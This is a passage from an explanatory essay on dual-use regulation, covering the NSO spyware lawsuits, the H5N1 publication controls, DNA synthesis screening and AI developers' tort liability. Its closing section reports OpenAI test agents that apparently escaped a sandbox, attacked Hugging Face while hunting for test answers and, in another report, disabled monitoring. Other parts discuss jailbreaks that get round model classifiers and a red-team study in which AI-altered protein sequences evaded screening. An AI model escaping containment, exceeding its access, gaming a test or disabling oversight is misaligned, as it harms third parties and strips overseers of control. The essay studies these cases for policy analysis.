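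On December 2, 2026, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO "had full access" to what the previous government had collected with Pegasus, including from his own communications. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, notes that NSO did not respond, but that in 2024 it had said only clients operate the system and its employees cannot see the intelligence. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal documents show it running the infrastructure that delivers Pegasus and monitoring customers' systems. Amnesty's finding does not prove Tusk's allegation, because NSO could monitor a system without reading the intercepted messages, but it makes it harder for NSO to claim that it knows nothing about its product after handing it over.

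### WhatsApp v. NSO: immunity and disclosure

In October 2019, WhatsApp and its owner Facebook, now Meta, sued NSO in California for sending spyware through WhatsApp to about 1,400 phones. NSO tried to end the case by claiming the immunity that protects foreign governments, arguing that it had acted as their agent.

Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm’s Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021) reports that a federal appeals court rejected NSO's claim of immunity by three votes to none. The judges held that whatever customers did with Pegasus "does not render NSO an 'agency or instrumentality of a foreign state'", in an opinion quoted by Courthouse News. The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal, according to MediaPost's *Spyware Company NSO Unlawfully Hacked WhatsApp, Judge Rules*.

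NSO then argued that Israeli law prevented it from handing over evidence. *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, by Davis Polk, the law firm that represented WhatsApp, says that Judge Phyllis Hamilton rejected this argument in November 2023 for evidence that was specific and important enough. She later clarified that this evidence included Pegasus's source code.

NSO produced part of the code, but only Israeli citizens in Israel could look at it. NSO suggested that WhatsApp hire Israeli lawyers to read it or ask the Israeli government for an export licence to use it in America. In the *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment* (2024) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hamilton called the restriction "simply impracticable" for a case in her court. Because NSO, citing export control, had withheld the code that would have shown how its system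 selected WhatsApp's servers, she treated it as established that NSO had deliberately chosen those in California.

In the same ruling, on December 20, 2024, Hamilton found NSO liable without a trial. NSO had built a modified version of WhatsApp that sent messages no ordinary user could send. Before installing Pegasus, NSO used WhatsApp's servers to learn which operating system the target's phone ran and how its memory was arranged. Hamilton decided that this exceeded the access WhatsApp allows its users and broke the federal computer fraud law, a similar California law and WhatsApp's terms of service. She inferred intent from NSO's redesign of Pegasus after WhatsApp blocked it.

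NSO also argued that its government clients, not NSO, had obtained the information. Hamilton answered that the federal law covers people who conspire with the person who breaks in, so NSO could not avoid liability by leaving its customers to obtain the information.

### The damages and the injunction

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and $167,254,000 in punitive damages against NSO, about 376 times as much. In October Judge Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the losses. She wrote in her *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that precedent would allow a higher ratio only for "particularly egregious" behaviour, and that courts had not yet decided enough cases about smartphone surveillance for her to classify NSO's conduct that way. She added that a consensus might emerge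 later.

The $4.4 million total is about 1.5% of the sales NSO said it had refused by 2021, so the money alone is unlikely to change how such a company behaves. The injunction Hamilton granted with it was a much greater threat. It bars NSO from making or selling technology that interacts with WhatsApp, reverse-engineering the service or opening accounts on it, and requires the company to destroy the relevant code. NSO had told her that such an order could "force NSO out of business".

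At the hearing, NSO did not dispute that Pegasus still collected WhatsApp messages. It argued that the collection was legal because it no longer used WhatsApp's servers to install the spyware, but it did not explain how the collection worked. Hamilton agreed with WhatsApp that this put the burden "improperly" on the victim, which would have had to work out what a company skilled at concealment was doing.

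NSO's claim that Pegasus served law enforcement was also poorly supported. Its expert witness, a former prosecutor, had never seen Pegasus in use and knew nothing about NSO's clients or their targets beyond what was public. NSO also cited newspaper articles about successful investigations while asking Hamilton to ignore articles about spying on journalists, and she ignored both sets of articles.

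NSO appealed, arguing that the injunction would cause irreparable harm to its business and keep the US government from using its products, CyberScoop reported. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) reports that Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, partly because she thought NSO was unlikely to win. NSO is challenging the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages, according to Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). It filed a reply in August 2026, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026), and the appeal still appears to be undecided.

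### The failed contempt motion of 2026

In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the injunction. A Meta investigator had attributed 23 new accounts and a series of malicious links to NSO. But WhatsApp did not reveal how the investigator had done this, because it feared that spyware companies would learn to avoid detection.

On October 16 Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. She found that WhatsApp had failed to prove a violation of the injunction by "clear and convincing evidence", but she did not find that NSO had obeyed it (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*). She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding details (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). A lawyer at Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete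 impunity for the spyware industry".

The ruling is consistent with Hamilton's treatment of NSO's source code, since each side lost when it withheld essential evidence. But it shows how hard it is to enforce a ban on software designed to be invisible. A judge can restrict secret evidence to each side's lawyers and experts, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of exposing WhatsApp's methods. If AI developers have to prove that someone misused a model, they could face the same choice, because the evidence might reveal how their monitoring works.

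### Whether the licence moved the burden of proof

Outside the American courts, licensing did help NSO. The company could answer an allegation by saying that a government had approved the sale, and its customers' names stayed secret. Critics then had to prove misuse by finding traces of the software on individual phones, though it was designed not to leave any. The Tel Aviv court left that burden with them.

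The American courts looked at NSO's own conduct and did not accept that its customers' status gave it immunity, that their role excused it, or that Israeli restrictions allowed it to withhold its code. The Israeli licences did not stop the US government from acting against NSO either. In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its rule on intrusion software, the Commerce Department put NSO on a list of foreign companies that need special permission to receive American technology. It had concluded that NSO supplied spyware that foreign governments used against officials, journalists, activists and others.

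Still, WhatsApp won because NSO had misused its servers, not because NSO had sold Pegasus to abusive governments. Hamilton kept the targets' identities and occupations out of the damages trial, and her injunction does not cover NSO's government customers. The precedent would be much less useful against a company that infected phones without using another company's servers.

The people whose phones were hacked have had more trouble than WhatsApp getting their cases heard. Hamilton's 2024 ruling lists three suits against NSO that other American judges had dismissed, mostly because the plaintiffs and the events were foreign. Journalists in El Salvador filed one and appealed its dismissal, and Khashoggi's widow filed another. WhatsApp could sue in California because it was based there and owned the servers.

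## Flu research, synthetic DNA and botulinum toxin: dual-use rules in biology

In 2012 the Dutch government required an export licence for a scientific paper about bird flu, much as Israel requires one for NSO's spyware. Flu researchers, companies that make DNA to order, and makers of botulinum toxin, a deadly poison also used as a medicine, agree that their work is dangerous, and each group has found a different way to go ahead with it.

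### The bird flu papers of 2011

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. The result mattered to public health because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. It also gave other people a possible starting point for making such a virus. That autumn Fouchier told the journal Science that his virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make.

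The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work. Before Science and Nature printed the papers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of independent experts, reviewed them for the government. In December it recommended publishing the main conclusions without the details that could help someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) called the recommendations "non-binding". The authors and journals could therefore publish everything unless the board persuaded them not to, so the burden of proof was on the officials.

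The government also said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need. This would have been a form of vetted access, for flu laboratories and health agencies instead of customers. At the end of March 2012 the board was still asking for such a system and noted that many of the difficulties were legal. Without one, the board in practice had to choose between sharing the details with everyone and sharing them with almost no one.

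Meanwhile, on January 20, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible, according to *NSABB*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that 40 researchers initiated the pause and that it lasted a year. Nobody had to prove anything to start it, because the researchers whose work it stopped had volunteered.

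The board changed its advice on March 30, after Fouchier and Kawaoka supplied more data and revised their papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some further corrections. Under the test set out in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create "a significant and near-term risk", or the possible harm was too great for any benefit to justify.

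The majority thought Fouchier's mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters concluded from the same paper that his viruses appeared to be as deadly as the original strain and that others could use the details immediately. They also doubted that laboratories watching for new strains would benefit soon.

Because the experts were so divided, the result depended heavily on who had the burden of proof. The board's test favored publication when there was doubt. If Fouchier had been required to show that nobody could misuse his paper, objections from a third of the board might well have stopped its publication.

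Fouchier's early remark had also made his position harder, because to get the paper published he needed the board to accept that the virus was less dangerous than he had made it sound. Such a change can be honest, since scientists learn more about a result as they analyse it. But a suspicious listener will notice that the danger, which had drawn attention to the work, seemed to shrink once it stood in the way of publication. Anthropic had the same problem in June 2026, when it defended a bypass as routine after months of describing Mythos as exceptional.

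### The Dutch licence

The Dutch government told Fouchier he needed an export permit, rather than asking him for voluntary changes. It cited European Union rules against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which also cover technical data about dangerous flu viruses.

Fouchier refused at first. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes him as saying "We do not want to create a precedent here". He relied on an exemption for basic scientific research, but a Dutch official replied that it did not apply. Fouchier's claims that the work would benefit vaccines and surveillance had helped him in Washington, where the board wanted practical reasons to publish, but they made it harder to argue in the Netherlands that the work was purely basic research.

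According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), publishing without a licence could have been punished by up to six years in prison. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence on April 27, 2012. *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus sued to establish that researchers did not need export licences for such papers. The government won the first ruling, in September 2013, as CIDRAP reported in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling because Fouchier had already applied for and received his licence, so the lower court had had no dispute to decide. The annulment did not settle whether a government may require an export licence for a scientific paper. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under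 the Export Authorisation Process*, finds the scope of the basic-research exemption contentious in both Europe and the United States.

Under the Dutch approach, because the paper's subject was on a control list, Fouchier had to get permission or prove that an exemption covered him. Officials did not have to show that the paper would help anyone make a weapon. By applying for permission, he was able to publish but lost the chance of a ruling. Anthropic made a similar trade when it complied with the export order on Fable 5 and negotiated instead of suing.

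### From papers to experiments

The American board had also concluded that a finished manuscript was a bad place to begin a review, and US policy moved towards reviewing research before it started. The government introduced a review of risky projects in March 2012. In October 2014 it paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It ended that pause in December 2017 with a procedure that required scientists seeking funding to convince reviewers that each project's benefits justified its risks.

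President Trump went further in May 2025 with an order that paused federal support for gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new or stronger properties, until the government had a stricter policy (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025). That July, NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments (Reason, 2025).

The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released on July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers projects that meet two conditions. A project must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven results, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, for instance to public health, farming or the economy.

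Scientists must state in writing whether their project meets this definition. If it might, they and their institution must assess the risks and benefits, and an independent board must review the project to ensure it falls outside the definition. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless. If one is false, the researcher or institution can lose up to five years of federal funding for life sciences.

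The test is nearly the reverse of the one in 2012, when officials needed a reason to hold back a paper. Applicants now have to show that an experiment is outside a forbidden category. A project's benefits can count in deciding whether it belongs in that category, but the policy forbids funding any project that does.

Applicants can't easily tell where the boundary lies. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lenient or too strict. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a public statement in which the American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting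 down such broadly defined categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

The government chose this breadth deliberately and calls it a move from lists to risks. A list of named germs is clear to scientists but leaves out anything new. A definition based on risk can cover organisms nobody has made yet, such as "mirror" microbes built from mirror-image molecules, but applicants have to guess how a reviewer will interpret it.

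The ban does not cover privately funded work or most computational work. Researchers may use software to design a new agent, provided they do not work with certain foreign countries or institutions. The restrictions begin when they plan to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the government's response to AI as a group of officials who will monitor developments. The policy therefore relies heavily on controlling the step at which a design becomes physical material.

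### Firms that sell DNA and check the orders

A laboratory can order a gene online from a company that builds DNA to a customer's specification. Most orders are routine, but the same service could supply parts of a dangerous virus or the code for a toxin. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations began developing software to check orders after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. The software compares each order with known dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, the company looks at who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

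Mehta and Hopkins (2026) explain in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that DNA suppliers formed a consortium with common standards, partly to stop buyers from shopping around for a company that did not screen orders. The US government did not issue guidance until 2010, and that guidance was voluntary.

The arrangement is very similar to Anthropic's for Fable 5. In both, a company sells to the public, software examines each request, and a customer with a good reason can get what others cannot. But DNA takes days to make and ship, so an employee can investigate a suspicious order before it ships. A model's user expects an answer in seconds, which leaves no time for an employee to review the classifier's decision.

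### The 2025 study of AI-altered sequences

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. But a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and AI protein-design tools can propose a different sequence that may keep that shape. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann set out to test whether such sequences would get past the software.

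The researchers worked entirely on computers, and their first trial used ricin, a plant toxin. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that virtually all of the potentially harmful sequences passed screening when the team sent them to four DNA companies. The larger study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), found that thousands of altered versions went undetected. A later review, *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, reports that before the repair, altered versions of certain proteins evaded at least one screening program in every case, and that the updated software flagged 97% of such sequences.

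Nobody in the study had made the proteins, so the 97% figure does not mean that the danger fell by that proportion. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* points out that the severity of the weakness was unclear without experiments. If an altered sequence gets past the software but its protein no longer works, the buyer has gained nothing. With the Fable 5 bypass, it was similarly unclear what users could do after getting past the classifier.

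Ordinary tests had not exposed the problem. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* describes a blind comparison by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, in which every screening tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences in a baseline set. Such a test shows whether a tool detects the sequences it is already expected to catch. Testing what happens when a sequence is altered requires an attacker, or someone acting as one.

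At a workshop in October 2023, Horvitz recalled, the White House official then responsible for biosecurity held up the paper and advised against distributing it. The team handled disclosure much as software researchers do, working privately with DNA and screening companies, which updated their software, before publishing in Science in October 2025. The paper left out the most sensitive data and code. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, supplies this material to researchers after checking their identity and purpose. The American flu board had wanted this kind of system in 2012.

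Two years is far longer than the 60 days Rapid7 usually allows a software maker. The delay was easier to justify here because the companies that needed the information already had it, so publication would mostly have informed everybody else. In 2026 the same team tested four updated programs on shorter pieces of altered sequences. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports that two of them reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, and that upgrades improved the other two. It still urges developers to find methods that do not depend on resemblance, since screening by resemblance would miss a protein unlike anything on the list.

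### Asking to be regulated

Several DNA companies want the government to make screening compulsory. In June 2026 their leaders signed an open letter with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, warning that AI could erode the "knowledge barriers" that had kept biological weapons from people who wanted them. FAI helped organise the letter, and its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents the letter as proof of wide agreement.

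Signing asked little of the AI companies, because the letter called for rules on the DNA makers' product. The DNA makers were asking to be regulated themselves, but they also had something to gain. Screening costs money, and a supplier that screens loses business to one that doesn't. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. A law would make suppliers that skip screening pay for it too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also entrench large companies, which can afford compliance more easily.

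Critics make the same accusation against Anthropic, but the DNA firms' credibility seems to have survived it well. Democratic and Republican administrations have both built on the firms' practices. When the 2025 study exposed the weakness in their software, it was repaired, testing became stricter, and the firms kept selling. The specialists who criticised the policy that followed said it was too narrow and didn't accuse the firms of inventing the danger.

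One likely reason is that the DNA suppliers' warning does not advertise their product. Nobody buys DNA because it could also be used to make a virus, whereas a model's skill at finding software flaws makes it both dangerous and attractive to customers. The suppliers had also been screening for well over a decade before they asked for a law, and they let outsiders attack their safeguard and report that it failed. Some of the difference may be luck, since no one has yet traced a biological attack to a DNA order.

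### The state of screening law

The United States issued a new policy on synthetic DNA screening on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised.

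| Place | Measure | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must use certified suppliers |
| United States, proposed | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Every supplier that sells to American customers |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | No one, because it is voluntary |
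| European Union, proposed | Biotech Act of December 2025 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |

Mehta and Hopkins report that the EU proposal includes fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and they expect it to be adopted in 2027. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes the American bill, which comes from Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar.

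Until Congress acts, privately funded buyers can still use suppliers that do not screen. About 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the policy applies only to newly sold DNA-making machines, so the many already in laboratories could still be misused (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting in Science).

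For the suppliers it covers, the policy sets a clearer burden of proof than anything that applies to AI models. A supplier must show before the sale that its screening works, and NIST judges the evidence. NIST will also write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening by trying to get past it. The old system relied largely on suppliers' own declarations, just as the public still relied on Anthropic's judgement when Fable 5 went on sale.

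DNA is easier to regulate this way because an agency can list most of the dangerous sequences and count how many a program misses, whereas nobody can list every request that might help a hacker. NIST may struggle to do the job, since its duties under the policy depend on funding it does not yet have.

### Botulinum toxin: the same substance in two quantities

Botulinum toxin stops nerves from signalling to muscles. A large enough dose paralyses the muscles a person needs to breathe, but a tiny injection relaxes a single overactive muscle, and doctors use the toxin to treat spasms, migraine and wrinkles. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved it as a medicine in 1989.

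International law distinguishes medical use of botulinum toxin from weapons use by purpose and amount. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A clinic can therefore keep the toxin in the amounts it needs to treat patients, even though the same molecule could be used in a weapon.

American law is similar but more detailed. Botulinum toxin is on the federal list of select agents, the germs and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. Laboratories that hold more than a small set amount must register, secure the material and put their staff through security checks. Smaller holdings are exempt from most of these rules, but anyone who transfers the toxin must check that the recipient has a legitimate need for it. Approved medicines are exempt when used as drug law allows. The 2026 gain-of-function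 policy did not change these rules.

Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which must show through clinical trials that its product is safe and effective for a particular use. The FDA also requires botulinum toxin products to carry a prominent warning that the toxin's effects can spread beyond the injection site. Nobody treats this warning as a boast or a reason not to sell the drug, because it is mandatory and every rival with a similar product must print nearly the same one. An AI developer that writes its own warning doesn't have this protection from suspicion.

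Supply is the weakest part of the system. In 2004 four people in Florida suffered severe paralysis after injections of highly concentrated botulinum toxin that was not an approved medicine. In 2024 American health officials investigated harmful reactions to counterfeit or mishandled injections in 11 states. These failures were serious, but they harmed only the people who received the injections.

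### Physical limits and software limits

An ordinary vial of medicinal botulinum toxin contains far less than it would take to kill an adult, so the manufacturer has removed most of the danger before the product leaves the factory. A thief who steals the vial gets only that small amount, but a Fable 5 user gets answers from the full model to every request that the classifiers let through. David Sacks could therefore plausibly call Fable 5 Mythos with guardrails, though it would make little sense to describe the vial as a bioweapon with guardrails.

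The closest equivalent in AI to diluting a toxin is using a weaker model. Anthropic does this when it passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8. That part of the safeguard holds even against a clever user, because Opus 4.8 cannot supply an ability it lacks.

Quantity limits also make it risky to collect many vials illicitly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plotter needed 1,000 vials, bought one at a time, and that each purchase had a 1% chance of alerting someone. The chance of collecting them all unnoticed would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. A universal jailbreak doesn't carry this accumulating risk, because once one person discovers it, everyone who hears of it can use it.

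A company can repair software after selling it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, while a drug company cannot alter a vial it has sold and rarely knows what happened to it. But an AI company cannot take back an answer that a user has copied, just as a drug company cannot recover a stolen vial. Unlike someone with a vial, the user can also give the answer to thousands of people and still have it.

Delivery is the other physical limit, because a toxin has to get into each victim's body. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and determination, failed at this. It tried several times in the early 1990s to attack with botulinum toxin and apparently injured no one. Someone who gets past the biology safeguards on an AI model, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2025, would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and spread the result. DNA suppliers can block one of those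 steps. Someone who extracts a working cyberattack may only have to send it over the internet, so far fewer barriers remain if the classifier guarding against it fails.

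## Lawsuits: what a developer's own warnings prove against it

Unlike DNA suppliers and drug companies, which must satisfy rules before they sell, American AI developers mostly answer to courts after someone is harmed and sues. By then a developer may have spent years warning the public about what its models could do, and the plaintiff can use those warnings as evidence. California used OpenAI's warnings this way when it sued the company on November 16, 2026, over a break-in that OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction) had committed during a test.

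### What the plaintiff has to prove

Claims for accidental harm mostly fall under state tort law, which judges have developed case by case. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises this law in its Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. The plaintiff (the person suing) normally has to show that each element of a claim is more likely true than not.

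| Claim | Test in the newest Restatements | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer did not take reasonable care, given how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was and how burdensome precautions would have been, and this caused the harm | Plaintiff |
| Defective design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it | Plaintiff, but California can shift the burden to the seller |
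| Failure to warn | Reasonable warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them | Plaintiff |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it is not in common use | Plaintiff proves the facts, and the judge decides whether the activity qualifies |

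In a negligence case, a developer's public warning helps the plaintiff show that the harm was foreseeable, and it may include figures for judging whether the developer took reasonable care. Suppose a developer could have completely isolated a test network for $1 million, and had published an estimate that a model had a 2% chance of escaping and causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $2 million, so skipping the precaution looks unreasonable. If the estimate had been 0.5%, the expected damage would have been $500,000 and the developer would have a much better defence. A jury can reject either figure, but a company will find it hard to dispute an estimate it published.

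The warning does not prove carelessness. A developer that identified a danger and then paid for classifiers and outside testers can cite the warning as evidence that it took care. Its legal position is weaker if it described a danger and then left out an obvious precaution.

The plaintiff must also show that the harm would not have happened anyway, a test close to marginal risk. If an attacker could have got the same help from a rival's model, the developer can argue that its failure made no difference. That argument is harder for a company that has called its model's abilities exceptional, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If a jailbreak of Fable 5 reached those abilities, a hospital could quote Anthropic's description to show that an amateur attacker would have failed without them.

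In a claim about defective design, a developer that discloses its design choices can point the plaintiff to a safer alternative. In a case about Claude Opus 4, for example, a plaintiff could present the larger classifiers that Anthropic tested before release as the safer design, and Anthropic could reply that the smaller ones it released did better in automated tests. Since a 1978 ruling, *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a California plaintiff who shows that a product's design caused an injury can make the seller prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The developer's position is then somewhat like a drug company's, except that it has to prove this after an injury rather than before the sale.

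A warning protects the seller only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Telling buyers that a model can find software flaws does not help a hospital that never bought the model. A seller also usually cannot substitute a warning for a feasible safer design.

### Liability without fault

A few activities carry strict liability, which means that defendants are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that developing leading AI models is similar. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, bases his case on developers' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that guardrails are bound to be imperfect. Some risk therefore remains however careful everyone is, which is what the Restatement requires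 for strict liability. He thinks this rule would also spare juries from deciphering new research to decide what reasonable care means.

Anthropic's admission in June that it probably could not completely prevent universal jailbreaks would help the company in a negligence case. The law does not require the impossible, so a safeguard's failure does not by itself prove carelessness. But in a case about an abnormally dangerous activity, the admission would help the plaintiff prove that reasonable care does not remove the risk. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if that is true.

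Strict liability faces two large obstacles. The first is that courts have traditionally reserved it for activities that threaten physical injury or damage to property, while most cyberattacks cause losses of money or data. Porcaro acknowledges this, and thinks a case over a cyberattack that causes physical harm would have the best chance. The second obstacle is that the activity must be uncommon. Chatbots are widely used, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so the result may depend on whether a judge treats the activity as chatbot use or as training those models. California courts still use an older list of six factors, one of which is whether the activity's danger outweighs its value to the community. A developer whose model also repairs software would do fairly well on that factor.

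### Why a company's own words can be used against it

Federal and California rules both let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it to prove that the statements are true. Courts are generally wary of statements made outside court because the other side cannot question the speaker, but a company cannot reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine its own chief executive. A plaintiff can also use a warning just to show that the company knew of a risk, whether or not the warning described the risk accurately.

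The rule admits a developer's statements only when they are offered against it. A developer that wants to prove its safeguards were good therefore cannot use the rule to introduce its own press releases, and will usually need test records and witnesses. Admissibility also depends on who made the statement. Federal courts admit an employee's statements about their own work, while California's rule focuses on people authorised to speak for the company, so a chief executive's essay is easier to use than an engineer's post on social media.

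The company can still explain what it meant, or say that it exaggerated. But a developer that tells a jury it exaggerated its warnings will have a hard time convincing a legislature to believe the next one. In *A Model Too Powerful to Release* (Forrest, 2026), Katherine Forrest, a former judge, advised lawyers to read what developers publish about their models and "take it to heart". Her example was Anthropic, whose candour she praised.

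### When a criminal comes in between

Defendants often argue that the person who committed the crime should pay for it, but under the older Restatement that argument fails if the likelihood of such a crime was part of what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A hotel that leaves a side door broken after a series of thefts, for example, cannot put all the blame on the next thief. Under the newer version, courts reach much the same result by asking whether the harm came from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

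For an AI developer, those risks are often the ones described in its own publications. If a developer has written that criminals may use jailbreaks to attack hospitals, it can hardly claim that it didn't foresee such an attack. But the plaintiff still has to prove that the safeguards were unreasonably weak and that this weakness contributed to the harm. It would help the developer if the attacker needed 1,000 hours to get past the safeguards, but if the attacker copied a jailbreak that had been circulating for weeks, the developer would face questions about why it still worked.

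In 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, with exceptions for sellers that break certain laws. No comparable statute protects AI developers. NSO lost WhatsApp's lawsuit even though others had used its product, but the judge relied on NSO's own conduct and on computer fraud law.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran inside a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI disclosed that it ran the test "without production classifiers used to prevent models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity". State attorneys general quoted that sentence in their August 4 letter to the company, the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026).

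The agents got out, and about 700 of them attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It also found that they had reached five customer datasets. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

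OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the model's safeguards for the test, relying instead on the sandbox and the staff watching it to prevent harm. Developers argue that such safeguards can make a dangerous model safe to sell. OpenAI was not selling the model in this form, and no customer had jailbroken it.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta treats OpenAI's warnings as proof that it knew of the danger. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade", he writes, so an attack by "models it knew to be dangerous" was "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*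 (2026), he accuses the company of failing to provide the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for.

The two uses support each other, because a company that had described a danger in detail would find it harder to claim that it gave its assurances naively, without knowing of the danger.

The warnings are nonetheless the weaker evidence on foreseeability, because a company can say for years that AI could help attackers without expecting its own test agents to leave a particular sandbox. Bonta alleges more specifically that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. If he can prove that, he will hardly need the older warnings. OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented", but by building a sandbox to contain its agents, it showed that it had considered they might escape.

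Bonta also uses what OpenAI disclosed afterwards. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and a later OpenAI paper, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

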